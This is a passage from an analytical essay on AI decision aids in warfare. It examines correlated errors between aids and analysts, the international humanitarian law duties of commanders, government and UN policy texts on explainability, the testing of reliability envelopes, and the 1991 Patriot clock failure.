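| Copies the aid every time | 40 | 10 | 80% |

A commander who mistakes a copied report for an independent one would believe that 1 in 17 such calls is false, when 1 in 5 is. The mistake matters more where launchers are rare. If only one lorry in ten is a launcher, she would think this one is 64% likely to be a launcher, as it would be after two independent calls, when it is only 31% likely.

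No table of the aid's errors would warn her of this, because the 80% is correct in every row. She has to know what went into each report. In *Through a Glass, Darkly*, Marijan asks whether a commander must understand how each node of an AI system connects to the others. She doesn't need to for this purpose, and seeing the network's weights wouldn't help her. For the launcher aid, she only has to learn once, in training, that it takes only images. For a platform that draws on satellites, radars and intelligence reports, the sources may change from one output to the next, so she would need a list of them with each output.

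A list of inputs shows whether two sources used the same report, but sources with no data in common can still be wrong for the same reason. An inflatable decoy will fool both the drone's camera and the informant on the hill. Two sources can also use the same image differently. If the aid reacted to the mud and the analyst to the cylinder, their judgements are more independent than the list suggests. An account of the aid's workings could in principle show this, if the account was accurate. Testers can measure the overlap more directly by showing the analysts the same 2,000 images they gave the aid and counting how often both are wrong together. The commander can then see how often a lorry is a launcher when both identify it as one, without needing an explanation from either. This doesn't work for a one-off source such as tonight's informant, so she still has to ask him where he got his information.

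People may also have the list and fail to use it. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays, with or without an algorithm's predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history. The algorithm used only the X-ray, and the researchers told the radiologists so. Measured against the pooled opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, the algorithm was more accurate than 78% of the participants. Even so, its predictions didn't improve their average performance, while the clinical history did.

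In the statistical model that best fitted the data, the radiologists made two mistakes. They gave the algorithm's prediction too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image. In Agarwal and colleagues' analysis, too little weight alone would never make the advice harmful, but ignoring the overlap can. So a line on the screen that reads "image only" may achieve very little. If testers have measured the overlap, it might be better for the software to do the multiplication and show the commander the result.

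The same arithmetic applies to Hill and Blair's alternative to explanations. They would have several independently developed AI systems work on each problem, pass on only the outputs that survive a cross-check, and call in a human when the systems disagree. They compare this to artillery crews, who fire only when separately calculated solutions match. Checking one crew's solution against another's catches calculation errors because two crews rarely make the same one, but it can't catch a wrong grid reference that both crews were given.

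Large language models from different companies are not very independent of one another. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, put 568 forecasting questions with known answers to GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors (1 would be a perfect correlation). He gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. Some of the 0.77 comes from the questions, since a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. Newer models have also replaced these three. But *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) reports a similar pattern on multiple-choice legal questions, where models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

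Neither test involved targets, and image classifiers trained on different armies' data could be more independent than language models trained on much the same internet. But an army that buys the best systems available shouldn't count on that independence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among the more accurate models, and among those that share a developer or base architecture. Hill and Blair's case for treating disagreement as a warning looks sounder than their case for treating agreement as confirmation. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the Colombian questions, so a dissenting system can deserve a human's attention even though the vote is of little value.

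### The bridge that is no longer there

Suppose an aid recommends that a column take the northern road, which crosses a river. Enemy aircraft destroyed the bridge this morning, but the aid's map dates from last night. In the past, 95% of the aid's routes were passable. That figure may be accurate, and destroyed bridges probably caused some of the failures. But the figure is the same as it was yesterday, so the commander can't learn from it that this route is impassable.

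A line under the route would be enough, such as "assumes that the northern bridge is open; last image 18:00 yesterday". If the commander has heard about the attack, she rejects the route at once. If she hasn't, she can at least see that the image is many hours old and send someone to check the bridge.

On a map she would see the road cross the river, and would hardly need the line. The difficulty is greater when the recommendation doesn't show what it depends on. Suppose the aid advises her to hold her reserve in a certain village because troops there can reach either flank within forty minutes, but she sees only the village's name. The forty-minute estimate depends on the bridge, and she could know all about the attack without connecting it to the recommendation.

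The commander may also be the one missing a fact. Perhaps engineers laid a floating bridge at ten o'clock, and their report reached the aid but not her. If she overrules the recommendation because she believes the bridge is down, she ignores better information than her own. Lange's rule allows her to stop deferring when she has reasons that the aid plausibly didn't consider, but she can't apply it without some idea of what the aid did consider. With a list of the aid's inputs and the time of each, she could see whether her information or the aid's is out of date.

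A commander with a full account of how a decision aid works wouldn't know when it fails, unless the account listed the conditions for failure. She could understand how a route-planning program searches for the fastest route and still not know that its map was old.

Vredenburgh describes a civilian case with the same structure. The Australian government used an algorithm to detect welfare overpayments. It spread each person's annual income evenly across the year's fortnights. Many claimants had seasonal or irregular work and earned nothing in some fortnights, so the algorithm credited them with income they didn't have in those fortnights and issued mistaken debt notices. Once public campaigns had publicized the method, people could correct these mistakes without learning why the government had sent them a particular notice. They already knew their own earnings and needed to learn only that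 the algorithm assumed even income. They also had more time to work this out than a commander does.

A plan for a brigade may depend on three hundred assumptions, and a list that long is no more use in a hurry than the overlong explanations Wood objects to. Engineers can shorten the list without looking inside the aid by having the software rerun the problem, reversing one assumption at a time, and print only the assumptions that change the recommendation. This will miss combinations, such as two bridges that matter only if both are down, and testing every pair would take 44,850 more runs. It will also miss anything nobody entered as an assumption, such as the smoothness that Lindelauf and Meerveld warn about, which is part of the method and not the data. Staff would have to learn about that in training, as mechanism knowledge.

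Rules can also prevent some bad recommendations. An army might bar the aid from recommending any route over a bridge that nobody has observed in the past six hours. Such a rule works at any speed and gives the commander nothing to read, but it covers only a danger that someone anticipated. It wouldn't help if the enemy had opened a dam upstream and flooded the road on the far bank. A commander who has heard about the dam can catch that error if the aid's output lists a dry road as an assumption.

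Another weakness of the list of inputs is that it shows what the software received but not what affected its answer. An aid may receive the report of the attack and still send the column north. Staff can check whether the report had an effect by deleting it and running the problem again. If the route and its estimated time are exactly the same, the report probably made no difference to them.

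## The view that the law requires a minimum of both

Some lawyers think the law already requires an army to know something about both when a system fails and why it gives its answers, so the army can't choose one over the other. They start from international humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, which limits how the parties to a war may fight. Much of it is in the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements them. More than 170 states have joined the Protocol. The United States, Israel and Turkey have not, although many of the same rules bind them as customary law. The diplomats who wrote the Protocol didn't have machine learning in mind, so anyone who applies it to a decision aid has to work out what some very general duties mean for an officer using one.

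### What an attacker must do

The basic rule is distinction, which allows attackers to aim only at enemy combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives such as tanks, ammunition dumps and missile launchers. The commander may attack the lorry beside the warehouse if it is a launcher, but not if it is a fuel tanker on its way to a bakery, whatever label the aid has given it.

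A commander will often be unsure whether a person is a civilian. Under Article 50 of Additional Protocol I, an attacker in doubt must treat the person as one. Article 52 has a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. The Protocol doesn't give a percentage at which doubt begins. When Britain ratified it, the government declared that the presumption applies only if substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the information reasonably available to her, and that it doesn't override her duty to protect her own troops. Israeli officers in Gaza reportedly let an error rate settle the doubt about particular people, but whether it can do so is a separate question.

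Proportionality limits attacks even on real launchers. If a night shift is working in the warehouse, the commander has to compare the civilian deaths and damage she expects with the concrete and direct military advantage she anticipates, and not attack if the harm would be excessive. An unreliable flag affects this comparison too, because the target might be a fuel tanker whose destruction would bring her almost no advantage.

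Article 57 contains the duties most relevant to a decision aid. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose weapons and tactics that avoid or minimise civilian harm, and they must call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. "Feasible" roughly means practically possible in the circumstances at the time. If a second drone is five minutes away and the lorry is parked for the night, the commander should send the drone, but she may not have time to do so if the lorry is already raising a missile.

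None of these articles mentions an explanation of a tool, but a commander can't carry out the duties well if she knows nothing about the aid. Without the test table, she may not realise that a flag at night leaves her with a doubt to resolve. To verify the target, she mostly needs supporting reasons, though an explanation of the flag may help her find them.

### Foreseeability and blame

The legal case against opaque systems is strongest for weapons, and Kwik and Van Engers (2021) make it in *Algorithmic fog of war*. They trace the problem to the reasons armies want automation, which include speed and the need to keep working when the enemy jams the radio link. Those needs lead armies to use AI in places that engineers can't describe in advance. When they wrote, Israel's Guardium, an unmanned ground vehicle, operated autonomously only along the border with Gaza, which is well mapped and changes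 little. In an enemy city, nobody can write a rule for everything the vehicle might meet, so engineers turn to machine learning and end up with a model that people can't follow. Designers may also reduce predictability on purpose, by letting a system go on learning in the field or by building in some randomness so that the enemy can't exploit predictable behavior.

IHL prohibits weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective, and weapons whose effects nobody can control. Kwik and Van Engers adopt a strict test of control, under which a weapon is unlawful if there is more than a remote possibility that it will behave unforeseeably. A state must therefore know how reliable the weapon is before fielding it. That knowledge is hard to guarantee with an opaque model, because conditions in the field may differ greatly from the model's training data. They conclude that AI with no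 degree of interpretability is inconsistent with states' obligations.

Their argument shows that the law needs prediction, but not quite that it needs explanation. In one of their own examples, the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal found that the M-87 Orkan, a rocket system, was an indiscriminate weapon when Serb forces fired it at Zagreb, because they couldn't direct it at specific targets in the city. Engineers could have explained every part of that rocket, but the judges needed to know how widely its warheads scattered at that range, which is part of a reliability envelope.

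The more sensible test of whether a weapon's effects are "unforeseeable" is whether its users know how often it errs and how far the damage can spread. If the word meant that nobody knows which shots will miss, every artillery piece would be unlawful. Kwik and Van Engers accept that the legal analysis depends on the environment for which the state intends the weapon. An army can therefore comply without understanding how an opaque weapon works internally, by using it only in conditions where testers have measured it well. Kwik and Van Engers's conclusion holds if tests can't establish what the weapon will do in those conditions, and looks too strong if they can.

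The case for explanation is stronger when it comes to repair. If a weapon hits the wrong target and the army has fielded hundreds of identical ones, engineers need to find the cause before the others repeat the error. Kwik and Van Engers quote Thomas Keeley, a developer of decision software, who warns that "you cannot fix what you cannot understand". Testing can reveal a fault, and engineers can sometimes train it away without finding the cause, but then they can be less confident that it won't return in another form. Wood agrees that engineers benefit from explanations, so the disagreement is mostly about whether commanders need them.

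Foreseeability also matters for blame. Criminal courts generally punish people for harm they meant to cause or knew would follow. In its 2003 judgment of Stanislav Galić, who commanded forces besieging Sarajevo, the Yugoslav tribunal also accepted recklessness but excluded mere negligence. The statute of the International Criminal Court is stricter, requiring intent and knowledge by default. Suppose the launcher aid flags a school bus at noon for reasons that nobody can reconstruct, and a commander approves a strike because she knows the aid is right 98% of the time in those conditions. She didn't mean to hit a bus or know that she would, and the developers could say the same. An opaque system might therefore leave nobody whom a court could convict for an unlawful death.

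A test table narrows the gap. If she had relied on the same flag at night, knowing that the aid errs on a quarter of night images, a court could ask why she took that risk. If the army never tested the aid at night, the court could ask whoever fielded it a similar question. The state remains responsible for what its armed forces do even if no individual is guilty. Investigators would also want a record of what the aid received, what it returned and who approved the result, which is close to what Creel calls run transparency. An army has to arrange for this record before the strike, but the commander doesn't have to read it then.

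All of this is harder to apply to the launcher aid than to an autonomous weapon. Kwik and Van Engers deal mainly with robots that act on the physical world, and set aside digital systems that only support or replace tactical decisions. A weapon can itself be indiscriminate, and Article 36 of the Protocol, from which the campaign group takes its name, requires states to review new weapons, means and methods of warfare before adopting them. Because a program that advises an officer doesn't itself attack anything, the duties fall mostly on the officer, through Article 57. Lawyers disagree about when such a program counts as a means or method of warfare that a state must review.

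### A minimum of each, then accuracy

Kwik and Van Engers return to the subject in *Performance or Explainability?* (2023), where they ask what an army should do when making a model easier to explain may reduce its performance, and improving its performance may make it harder to explain. They derive four tenets from principles of IHL that require performance and explainability, and turn these tenets into a guideline for choosing a model. IHL sets a minimum for both performance and explainability, and once a model reaches both, performance takes priority.

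The numbers in this example are invented. An army is choosing between four versions of the launcher aid for use in open desert by day. Its lawyers decide that the aid must be right at least 90% of the time in those conditions, and that each label must come with enough information for an analyst to check it against the image.

| Version | Labels that are right | What the analyst sees with each label |
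|---|---|---|
| Rules that engineers wrote | 84% | Every step from image to label |
| Simple model using measured features | 93% | How much each measurement counted |
| Neural network | 96% | The five most similar training images |
| Larger neural network | 98% | Only the label |

The engineers' rules fall below the minimum for performance, and the larger network falls below the minimum for explainability. The simple model explains its labels more fully than the smaller network does, but both reach the minimum, so the army should choose the smaller network for its accuracy. Someone who thought explainability mattered most would choose the engineers' rules. Someone who applied London's view of medicine, that accuracy should come first, would choose the larger network.

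Following the guideline therefore means using a less accurate network. In a thousand cases the smaller network makes 40 errors and the larger one makes 20. Suppose analysts can't catch any of the larger network's errors. They would then have to use the similar images to catch more than half of the smaller network's errors, without rejecting correct labels, for the army to end up with fewer errors. Analysts who study the image carefully will catch some of the larger network's errors too, so the similar images would have to help even more. Experiments can test whether explanations help people this much, but the law can't settle it.

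A defender of the explainability minimum could answer that the 98% was measured in tests, and that the enemy will try to make conditions in the field different. If the enemy welds cylinders onto ordinary lorries, analysts may notice from the similar images that something is wrong, while the larger network would just keep giving labels. This answer is strong if the tests are a poor guide to the field, but weak if the army uses the aid only where conditions match the tests and keeps checking its results.

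Much also depends on how high the minimums are, and IHL gives no figure for either. Kwik and Van Engers offer only qualitative guidelines, so a state has to set the levels itself. It also has to decide in which conditions to measure performance. The launcher aid would pass a 90% minimum on its average over the whole test but fail it badly at night, so a minimum for performance means little unless the aid meets it in the conditions in which the army will use it.

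Explainability is even harder to measure on a single scale, because different people need to understand different things. The five similar images may help an analyst judge a lorry but may not help an engineer understand why the network keeps making the same mistake. So a lawyer who says a model is "explainable enough" should specify for whom and for which task.

### A sound assessment without an explanation

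On the opposing reading, IHL requires a commander to make a sound assessment of the target but leaves open how she arrives at it. The wording of Article 57 supports this reading, since it requires the people planning an attack to verify that the objective is military but does not require them to understand each instrument they use for this. In Galić, the tribunal asked what a reasonably well-informed person, making reasonable use of the information available to the attacker, would have expected. When Britain ratified the Protocol, it declared that commanders have to base their decisions on their assessment of the information from all sources reasonably available to them at the time.

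Commanders have long used information whose origins they couldn't inspect. An intelligence officer may report that the lorry left a missile depot an hour ago and refuse to say whether he learned this from an informant or an intercepted call. Nobody supposes that the commander breaks the law by relying on him, provided she has reason to think such reports are accurate and checks what she can. On this reading, the launcher aid's flag is another such report, and she should weigh it according to the aid's record of accuracy.

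The contrary reading fits the treaty's words better than a separate requirement that every model be explainable to some degree. But making reasonable use of information involves knowing how it can mislead, and the commander can't learn from an error rate whether the intelligence officer's report is itself a copy of the aid's flag. So even on that reading, she must know at least what information went into each report, in addition to the error rate.

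The duty to do "everything feasible" to verify a target may well require a commander to look at a useful explanation when one is available and there's time to read it. Suppose the aid can show its inputs and the most similar training images at the press of a button, and the lorry isn't about to move, but she doesn't press the button. If the display would have exposed the mistake, she'll find it hard to argue that she did everything feasible. The duty can't require her to look at an explanation that is known to be misleading.

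The legal consequences are less clear when an army has bought an aid without such a button. Article 57 applies to those who plan or decide on an attack, and a procurement official who signed a contract two years earlier did neither. A duty to buy an explainable aid would have to come from a review under Article 36, if the state holds one, or from the general obligation to ensure respect for IHL. Kwik and Van Engers emphasize this general obligation. It's a plausible basis for a duty to test the aid and train its users, but a weaker one for a duty to provide a particular kind of display.

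### What governments have written down

In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI. They cover combat and non-combat uses, so they apply to decision aids. The "traceable" principle requires mechanism knowledge, because relevant personnel must have an appropriate understanding of the technology, its development and its operation. It also requires methods, data sources and documentation to be open to audit. The "reliable" principle calls for explicit, well-defined uses and for testing within them, which comes close to requiring a reliability envelope. Neither principle entitles a commander to know why an aid flagged a particular lorry.

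The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 governs autonomy in weapon systems. It requires testers to show that a weapon functions as anticipated in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and trained operators must be able to understand its interface readily. The directive also links weapons that use AI to the ethical principles. It covers "semi-autonomous" weapons, including some whose software only points out possible targets to an operator, but excludes systems that aren't weapons. It would probably cover the launcher aid as part of a missile battery, but not as a program on an intelligence analyst's laptop.

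In October 2021, NATO's members agreed on six principles for AI in defence generally. Under the one titled "Explainability and Traceability", AI applications will be appropriately understandable and transparent, including through review methods, sources and procedures. An ally could satisfy this principle with good documentation, without explaining any individual output.

Britain goes a little further. In November 2024 the Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI that applies across British defence, including to decision aids. It puts into practice the ministry's 2022 ethical principles, which require relevant people to appropriately understand AI-enabled systems "and their outputs". That could include understanding the reason for a particular output. But the ministry accepts that the necessary understanding varies with a person's role, and its examples include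 knowing a system's limits and the ways it can fail. An officer who knew the launcher aid's test table and had learned in training that the aid takes only images as input might well satisfy the ministry.

Pentagon, NATO and British policies all use the word "appropriate" or "appropriately", which leaves officials to decide how much understanding is enough. A government can also rewrite a policy without asking anyone else.

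### The talks in Geneva

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation with a special role under the Geneva Conventions, wants binding rules for autonomous weapons. In 2021 it called for a ban on those whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Because the proposed ban concerns a weapon's effects, a general account of what the weapon will do might be enough, without an explanation of each choice it makes.

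States have discussed such rules for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) drafted elements of a possible instrument. Changes to its draft show how unsure governments are about explanation.

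The *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on LAWS, dated 18 December, contains a prohibition on using an autonomous weapon if people can't anticipate and limit its effects as IHL requires. Under the text, states should test such weapons in realistic simulations, make sure that operators and the chain of command understand their capabilities and limitations, and provide understandable interfaces. They should also limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. Wood's officer uses much the same controls to keep her anti-tank weapon away from bulldozers. The words "explainability", "traceability" and "reliability" don't appear in that version of the text.

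According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, some participants complained in January 2026 that earlier agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability was missing. In March the campaign Stop Killer Robots argued that people can't adequately understand a weapon's effects unless it is predictable, traceable, reliable and explainable. The July draft largely met these demands. The ICRC, in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), reports that paragraph 39(c) of the draft required all four qualities in the weapons' operation and functioning. In the ICRC's view, this paragraph and the ban on weapons with uncontrollable effects put into practice the existing prohibition on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. That view is close to Kwik and Van Engers's position, since it makes some explainability part of what the law already requires.

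Other states didn't accept this. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, told delegations on 3 September that some of them regarded terms in paragraph 39 as neither agreed under IHL nor open to a shared interpretation. According to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), his compromise clarified the terms and replaced a duty to ensure understanding with a duty to ensure that people can understand, because, he said, "an understanding is difficult to ensure". A weapon with a very good manual that its crew hasn't read could meet the new requirement but not the old one.

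The group adopted its report by consensus the next day. A week later, In den Bosch said the result included a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another automatic transcript. Austria welcomed the consensus but complained that a few delegations had brought in fundamental changes at the last minute. Russia saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions.

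According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, Turkey's delegate said before the adoption that the elements create no new legal obligations, and that "must" in them reflects only duties a state already has. If that's right, nobody can use the report to prove that IHL demands explainability. At most, the report is evidence of what states were willing to describe together.

The texts compare as follows.

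| Text | Covers decision aids? | Mechanism knowledge | Reliability envelope | Case-level explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon principles, 2020 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 | Only as part of a weapon | Through the Pentagon principles | Yes | Not for each output |
| NATO principles, 2021 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Despite the title, not clearly |
| JSP 936, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Possibly, through understanding of outputs |
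| ICRC position, 2021 | No | Partly | Yes | Of effects, not each output |
| UN draft, July 2026 | No | Yes | Yes | Unclear |

The Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without deciding on binding rules. Anews reported in *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) that states gave the experts a new mandate for 2027 and 2028, and that they are to recommend in 2028 what legal form an instrument should take. The conference works by consensus. In October, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee, but the United States and Russia reportedly opposed an immediate mandate to negotiate a treaty. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* adds that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the mandate uses "develop" instead.

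As of December 2026, IHL applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any other weapon, and the convention has no protocol on them. A future protocol might not cover the launcher aid. In den Bosch told delegations on 4 September that the group's characterisation depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. An aid that can only advise an officer wouldn't meet that characterisation. The same software connected to a missile could meet it if the combined system were able to select and attack a vehicle without her, even if the army always asked for her approval.

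## Can failure regions be mapped before a war?

Wood holds that a soldier needs to know only when a weapon fails, while Kwik and Van Engers argue against opaque weapons. Both positions depend on how much an army can learn in peacetime about where a system will fail in war.

### Building a reliability envelope

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, apply to AI the methods engineers use to estimate how often machines break down. They hold that a reliability claim is valid only if it comes with a definition of failure, a statement of the operating conditions, and evidence. By that standard, "the launcher aid is 98% reliable" is not a valid claim on its own, because it includes none of the three.

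Defining failure takes some thought. The test team counted false flags and missed launchers together in its table, as though killing a tanker driver and letting a missile fly mattered equally. The team also has to decide how to score an aid that can decline to answer. Pan and colleagues consider a system reliable when it detects that it lacks support for a conclusion and passes the case to a human. That seems right, but an aid that passed every case to a human would then never fail, so the team also has to report how often the aid abstains.

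Next the team lists the conditions that might matter, such as light, terrain, weather, camera height and whether a tarpaulin covers the vehicle. For each condition it collects images whose correct answers it already knows and counts the aid's errors. The resulting error rate is only an estimate. In the test table the aid got 100 of 400 night images wrong, and another 400 night images would probably have given a slightly different number. A 95% interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that captures the true rate about 95 times in 100. For night the interval runs from about 21% to 29%, and for open desert by day, with 20 errors in 1,000 images, from about 1.3% to 3.1%.

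Then the team searches these rows for groups of cases with unusually high error rates. Suppose it finds 12 night images of covered lorries next to buildings, and the aid got six of them wrong. The error rate is 50%, but the group may not be a failure region. Even if the aid erred on 25% of night images of every kind, a group of 12 would contain six or more errors about one time in 18, so a team that searched 50 such groups would expect to find two or three of them by chance. The team therefore has to count errors again on new images of covered lorries next to buildings, because it picked out the original group for its high error rate.

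### 17.7 million trials

An aid that makes no errors in a test may still have an error rate above zero. If it errs in 1% of cases, the chance that it gets 300 images right in a row is 0.99^300, or about 5%. So after 300 trials without an error, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. If there are no errors in n trials, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without an error. A single error among the 300 would raise the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

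This arithmetic assumes that the trials are independent. If the 300 images show only ten vehicles, photographed 30 times each, and the aid gets all the pictures of a given vehicle right or all of them wrong, the team has in effect run only ten trials. Ten trials without an error support only the claim that the error rate is below about 26%.

Suppose that ten conditions matter and each has three levels, such as clear, hazy or dusty for weather. That makes 3^10, or 59,049, combinations. At 300 trials each, the team needs about 17.7 million images of vehicles whose identity it knows. Collecting one image every minute, day and night, would take nearly 34 years.

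Some of these combinations, such as snow in the desert in July, never occur and don't need testing. But a war can easily involve more than ten conditions, so a team has to take shortcuts to finish the tests. Each shortcut replaces some of the trials with an assumption.

| Method | Trials | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Test every combination | 17.7 million | The list of conditions is complete |
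| Test every pair of settings | 2,700 | No failure needs three conditions together |
| Simulate every combination | 17.7 million, by computer | The simulator reproduces whatever causes failures |
| Test 200 priority combinations | 60,000 | Planners know where the army will use the aid |

Testing pairs of settings takes far fewer images than testing every combination, because each image tests many pairs at once. An image of a hazy town at night counts toward night with town, night with haze, and town with haze. With a carefully balanced plan, 2,700 images are enough to include every pair of settings 300 times. But the plan with the fewest images would leave out some combinations of three settings. If the aid fails only when a lorry is covered, at night and beside a building, but copes well enough with any two of those conditions, the team could miss the failure.

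Pan and colleagues recommend a related method, space-filling designs, which spread the tests across the whole range of conditions and vary several conditions at once. The tester then infers the error rate between the tested points from the points nearby. This relies on the assumption, which Lindelauf and Meerveld warn about, that performance changes smoothly, so an aid that does well at 200 metres and at 400 should also do well at 300. Engineers can often rely on this assumption for an engine's temperature, but it is less safe for a neural network. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, cite findings that AI models are often brittle near the limits of their competence, and that people find it hard to anticipate those limits.

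Simulation makes the large numbers manageable. A computer that rendered and labelled 100 images a second would get through all 17.7 million in about two days. Browne and Bailey, who think an AI system may need thousands of simulated sorties, expect simulators to make such broad testing more practical. But a simulator contains only what its programmers put into it. If nobody programmed the glare from a wet tarpaulin under a street lamp, the aid can pass the simulated test and still fail in the street. The team can check the simulator by comparing the aid's error rates on simulated and real images in a few dozen conditions. However, the team needs the simulator for conditions where it has no real images, and this check tells it little about those.

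Priority regions are the most natural choice for an army, because planners have some idea where they expect to fight. Pan and colleagues also want testers to concentrate on conditions in which failures are likely or severe, and to create these conditions more often than they would occur in use. This finds more failures with the same amount of testing, but testers can't report the test's error rate as the field error rate, because they chose hard cases. To estimate the field rate, they would have to weight the results for each condition by how often that condition will occur, which requires another forecast about the war.

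An army can also map where the aid works and treat everything else as unsafe. This takes much less testing. Fifty combinations around open desert by day, with 300 clean images each, take 15,000 images, and the army can forbid use at night without knowing how the aid fails then. The reliability view needs only this smaller map. But an army that follows it strictly will switch the aid off for much of the war, and commanders under pressure will want to use it outside the tested area. They would be guessing, because the map doesn't show how unreliable the aid is there.

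### When the war differs from the test

All of these methods, including the full 17.7 million trials, assume that the system will behave in use as it behaved under test.

Distribution shift, a difference between the conditions of testing and those of use, breaks this assumption. The problem is mild if the army fights at night more often than it tested at night, because the team can recalculate the average from the rows of the table. It is serious if the army goes somewhere that has no row, because the table doesn't help there. Browne and Bailey give the example of a vision system that learned mostly from desert terrain and is then used in a jungle. The developers would probably foresee trouble in the jungle, but they are less likely to foresee it from a new type of drone camera that sharpens edges slightly differently.

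An enemy makes matters worse because he chooses the conditions. Suppose that one in a thousand ways of arranging a load on a lorry makes the aid miss a launcher. A team that tests 300 random arrangements has about a three in four chance of never seeing the problem, and if the team does see it, the problem looks rare. An enemy who finds one such arrangement can use it on every launcher he has. The aid then misses nearly all of his launchers instead of one in a thousand, even though the aid hasn't changed. He can find the arrangement without understanding the aid, by watching which of his vehicles survive.

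Testers can hire people to play the enemy and try to fool the aid. If a skilled team fails for three months, that is some evidence that the enemy will find it difficult. The test can't give an error rate, because there is no population of enemy tricks to sample at random. So a reliability envelope that covers deception has to list the kinds it covers, such as tarpaulins and welded cylinders. The army knows only that its own people didn't think of other kinds or didn't get them to work.

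The army will respond to a new trick by retraining the aid, which makes the existing map less reliable. Pan and colleagues insist that evidence applies only to the exact configuration tested, and that any change to a model, tool or workflow calls for new tests of whatever it affects. Browne and Bailey warn that a system that was ready when the army fielded it may stop being ready after retraining or drift. With stored images, a team can rerun all the old tests on a new version in hours. This would show if the aid can now detect welded cylinders but can no longer recognise a tanker. But it can't show how the new version handles what the enemy has started doing since, and the tests become less informative each time the developers adjust the model to do well on the same images. An enemy who changes his methods every fortnight can force the army to choose between keeping an aid whose map is out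 of date and using a retrained one whose failures are mostly unmapped.

Some systems include a detector that compares each new image with the training set and raises an alarm if the image looks unfamiliar. These detectors also make errors. If a detector catches 90% of unfamiliar images and raises a false alarm on 5% of familiar ones, and 20 of the next 1,000 images are unfamiliar, it will catch 18 of them, miss two, and raise 49 false alarms. Only 18 of the 67 alarms would be real, and a busy crew may start to ignore them.

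Testers can lower the threshold to miss fewer unfamiliar images, but this causes more false alarms. They can also monitor the stream of images and react when alarms become more frequent than usual. Pan and colleagues point out that reducing false alarms from this kind of monitor delays detection. On these numbers, the crew would normally see about 50 alarms in 1,000 images, so 67 would stand out. In the first 100 images, nobody would notice the difference between five alarms and about seven. By the time the monitor has processed enough images to detect the change, the army may have acted on hundreds of labels.

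The 90% also came from a test in which someone chose the unfamiliar images. A detector that reliably flags jungle may miss an inflatable decoy, because a good decoy looks like something in the training set. Detectors are useful as a warning, but they can't guarantee that the aid is still inside its envelope.

### What mechanism knowledge adds

If testers can't cover all the conditions, knowing how a system works can sometimes fill the gap. The clearest military example involves a clock.

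On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot air defence battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 Americans. The General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, explained the failure in *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992). The Patriot's computer counted the time since it was switched on, and lost a little precision when it converted the count for its calculations. The resulting error grew with the count, from 0.0034 seconds after an hour to about a third of a second after 100 hours. The computer used the time to work out where the radar should look for the missile next, so a battery that had run for long enough looked in the wrong place.

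Two weeks before the attack, the Patriot Project Office, the Army office responsible for the software, received Israeli data showing that the area the radar searched had shifted by 20% after eight hours of running. Officials told GAO that the Patriot can't track a Scud once the shift reaches 50%. Because the shift is proportional to running time, a simple calculation gives a limit of about 20 hours, and the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100.

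The Israeli measurement alone would have shown that accuracy was lower at eight hours, but not whether it would level off, recover or keep getting worse. Someone who knew the cause could work out the system's operating limit without testing it at 20 hours. The Army could also have found the fault with a long enough test, and later ran one. But somebody first has to think of "hours since switched on" as a condition to test, and the Army had designed the Patriot to move often and run for only a few hours in one place.

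The Army had the data and knowledge to calculate when the Patriot batteries would fail, but didn't do the calculation. Officials assumed that nobody ran the batteries for that long. On 21 February 1991 they warned users that "very long run times" could cause a shift in where the radar looked for its target, without saying how long, and they sent a software correction that arrived the day after the attack on Dhahran. A commander who knew the limit was 20 hours could have restarted the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds. A warning about a failure region is of little use unless it gives the boundary, and here finding the boundary required combining a measurement with an account of the mechanism.

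Engineers can't predict a neural network's failures as precisely as a clock error that grows in proportion to time. The launcher aid takes only images, so smoke should make it less accurate. It was trained on launchers on exercise, so it may also do worse on launchers with wartime camouflage. These are good reasons to test smoke and camouflage first, and to keep the aid away from both until those tests are done. But this reasoning doesn't give an error rate, and it won't reveal a failure caused by a pattern in the weights that nobody has noticed.

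### The Patriot in 2003

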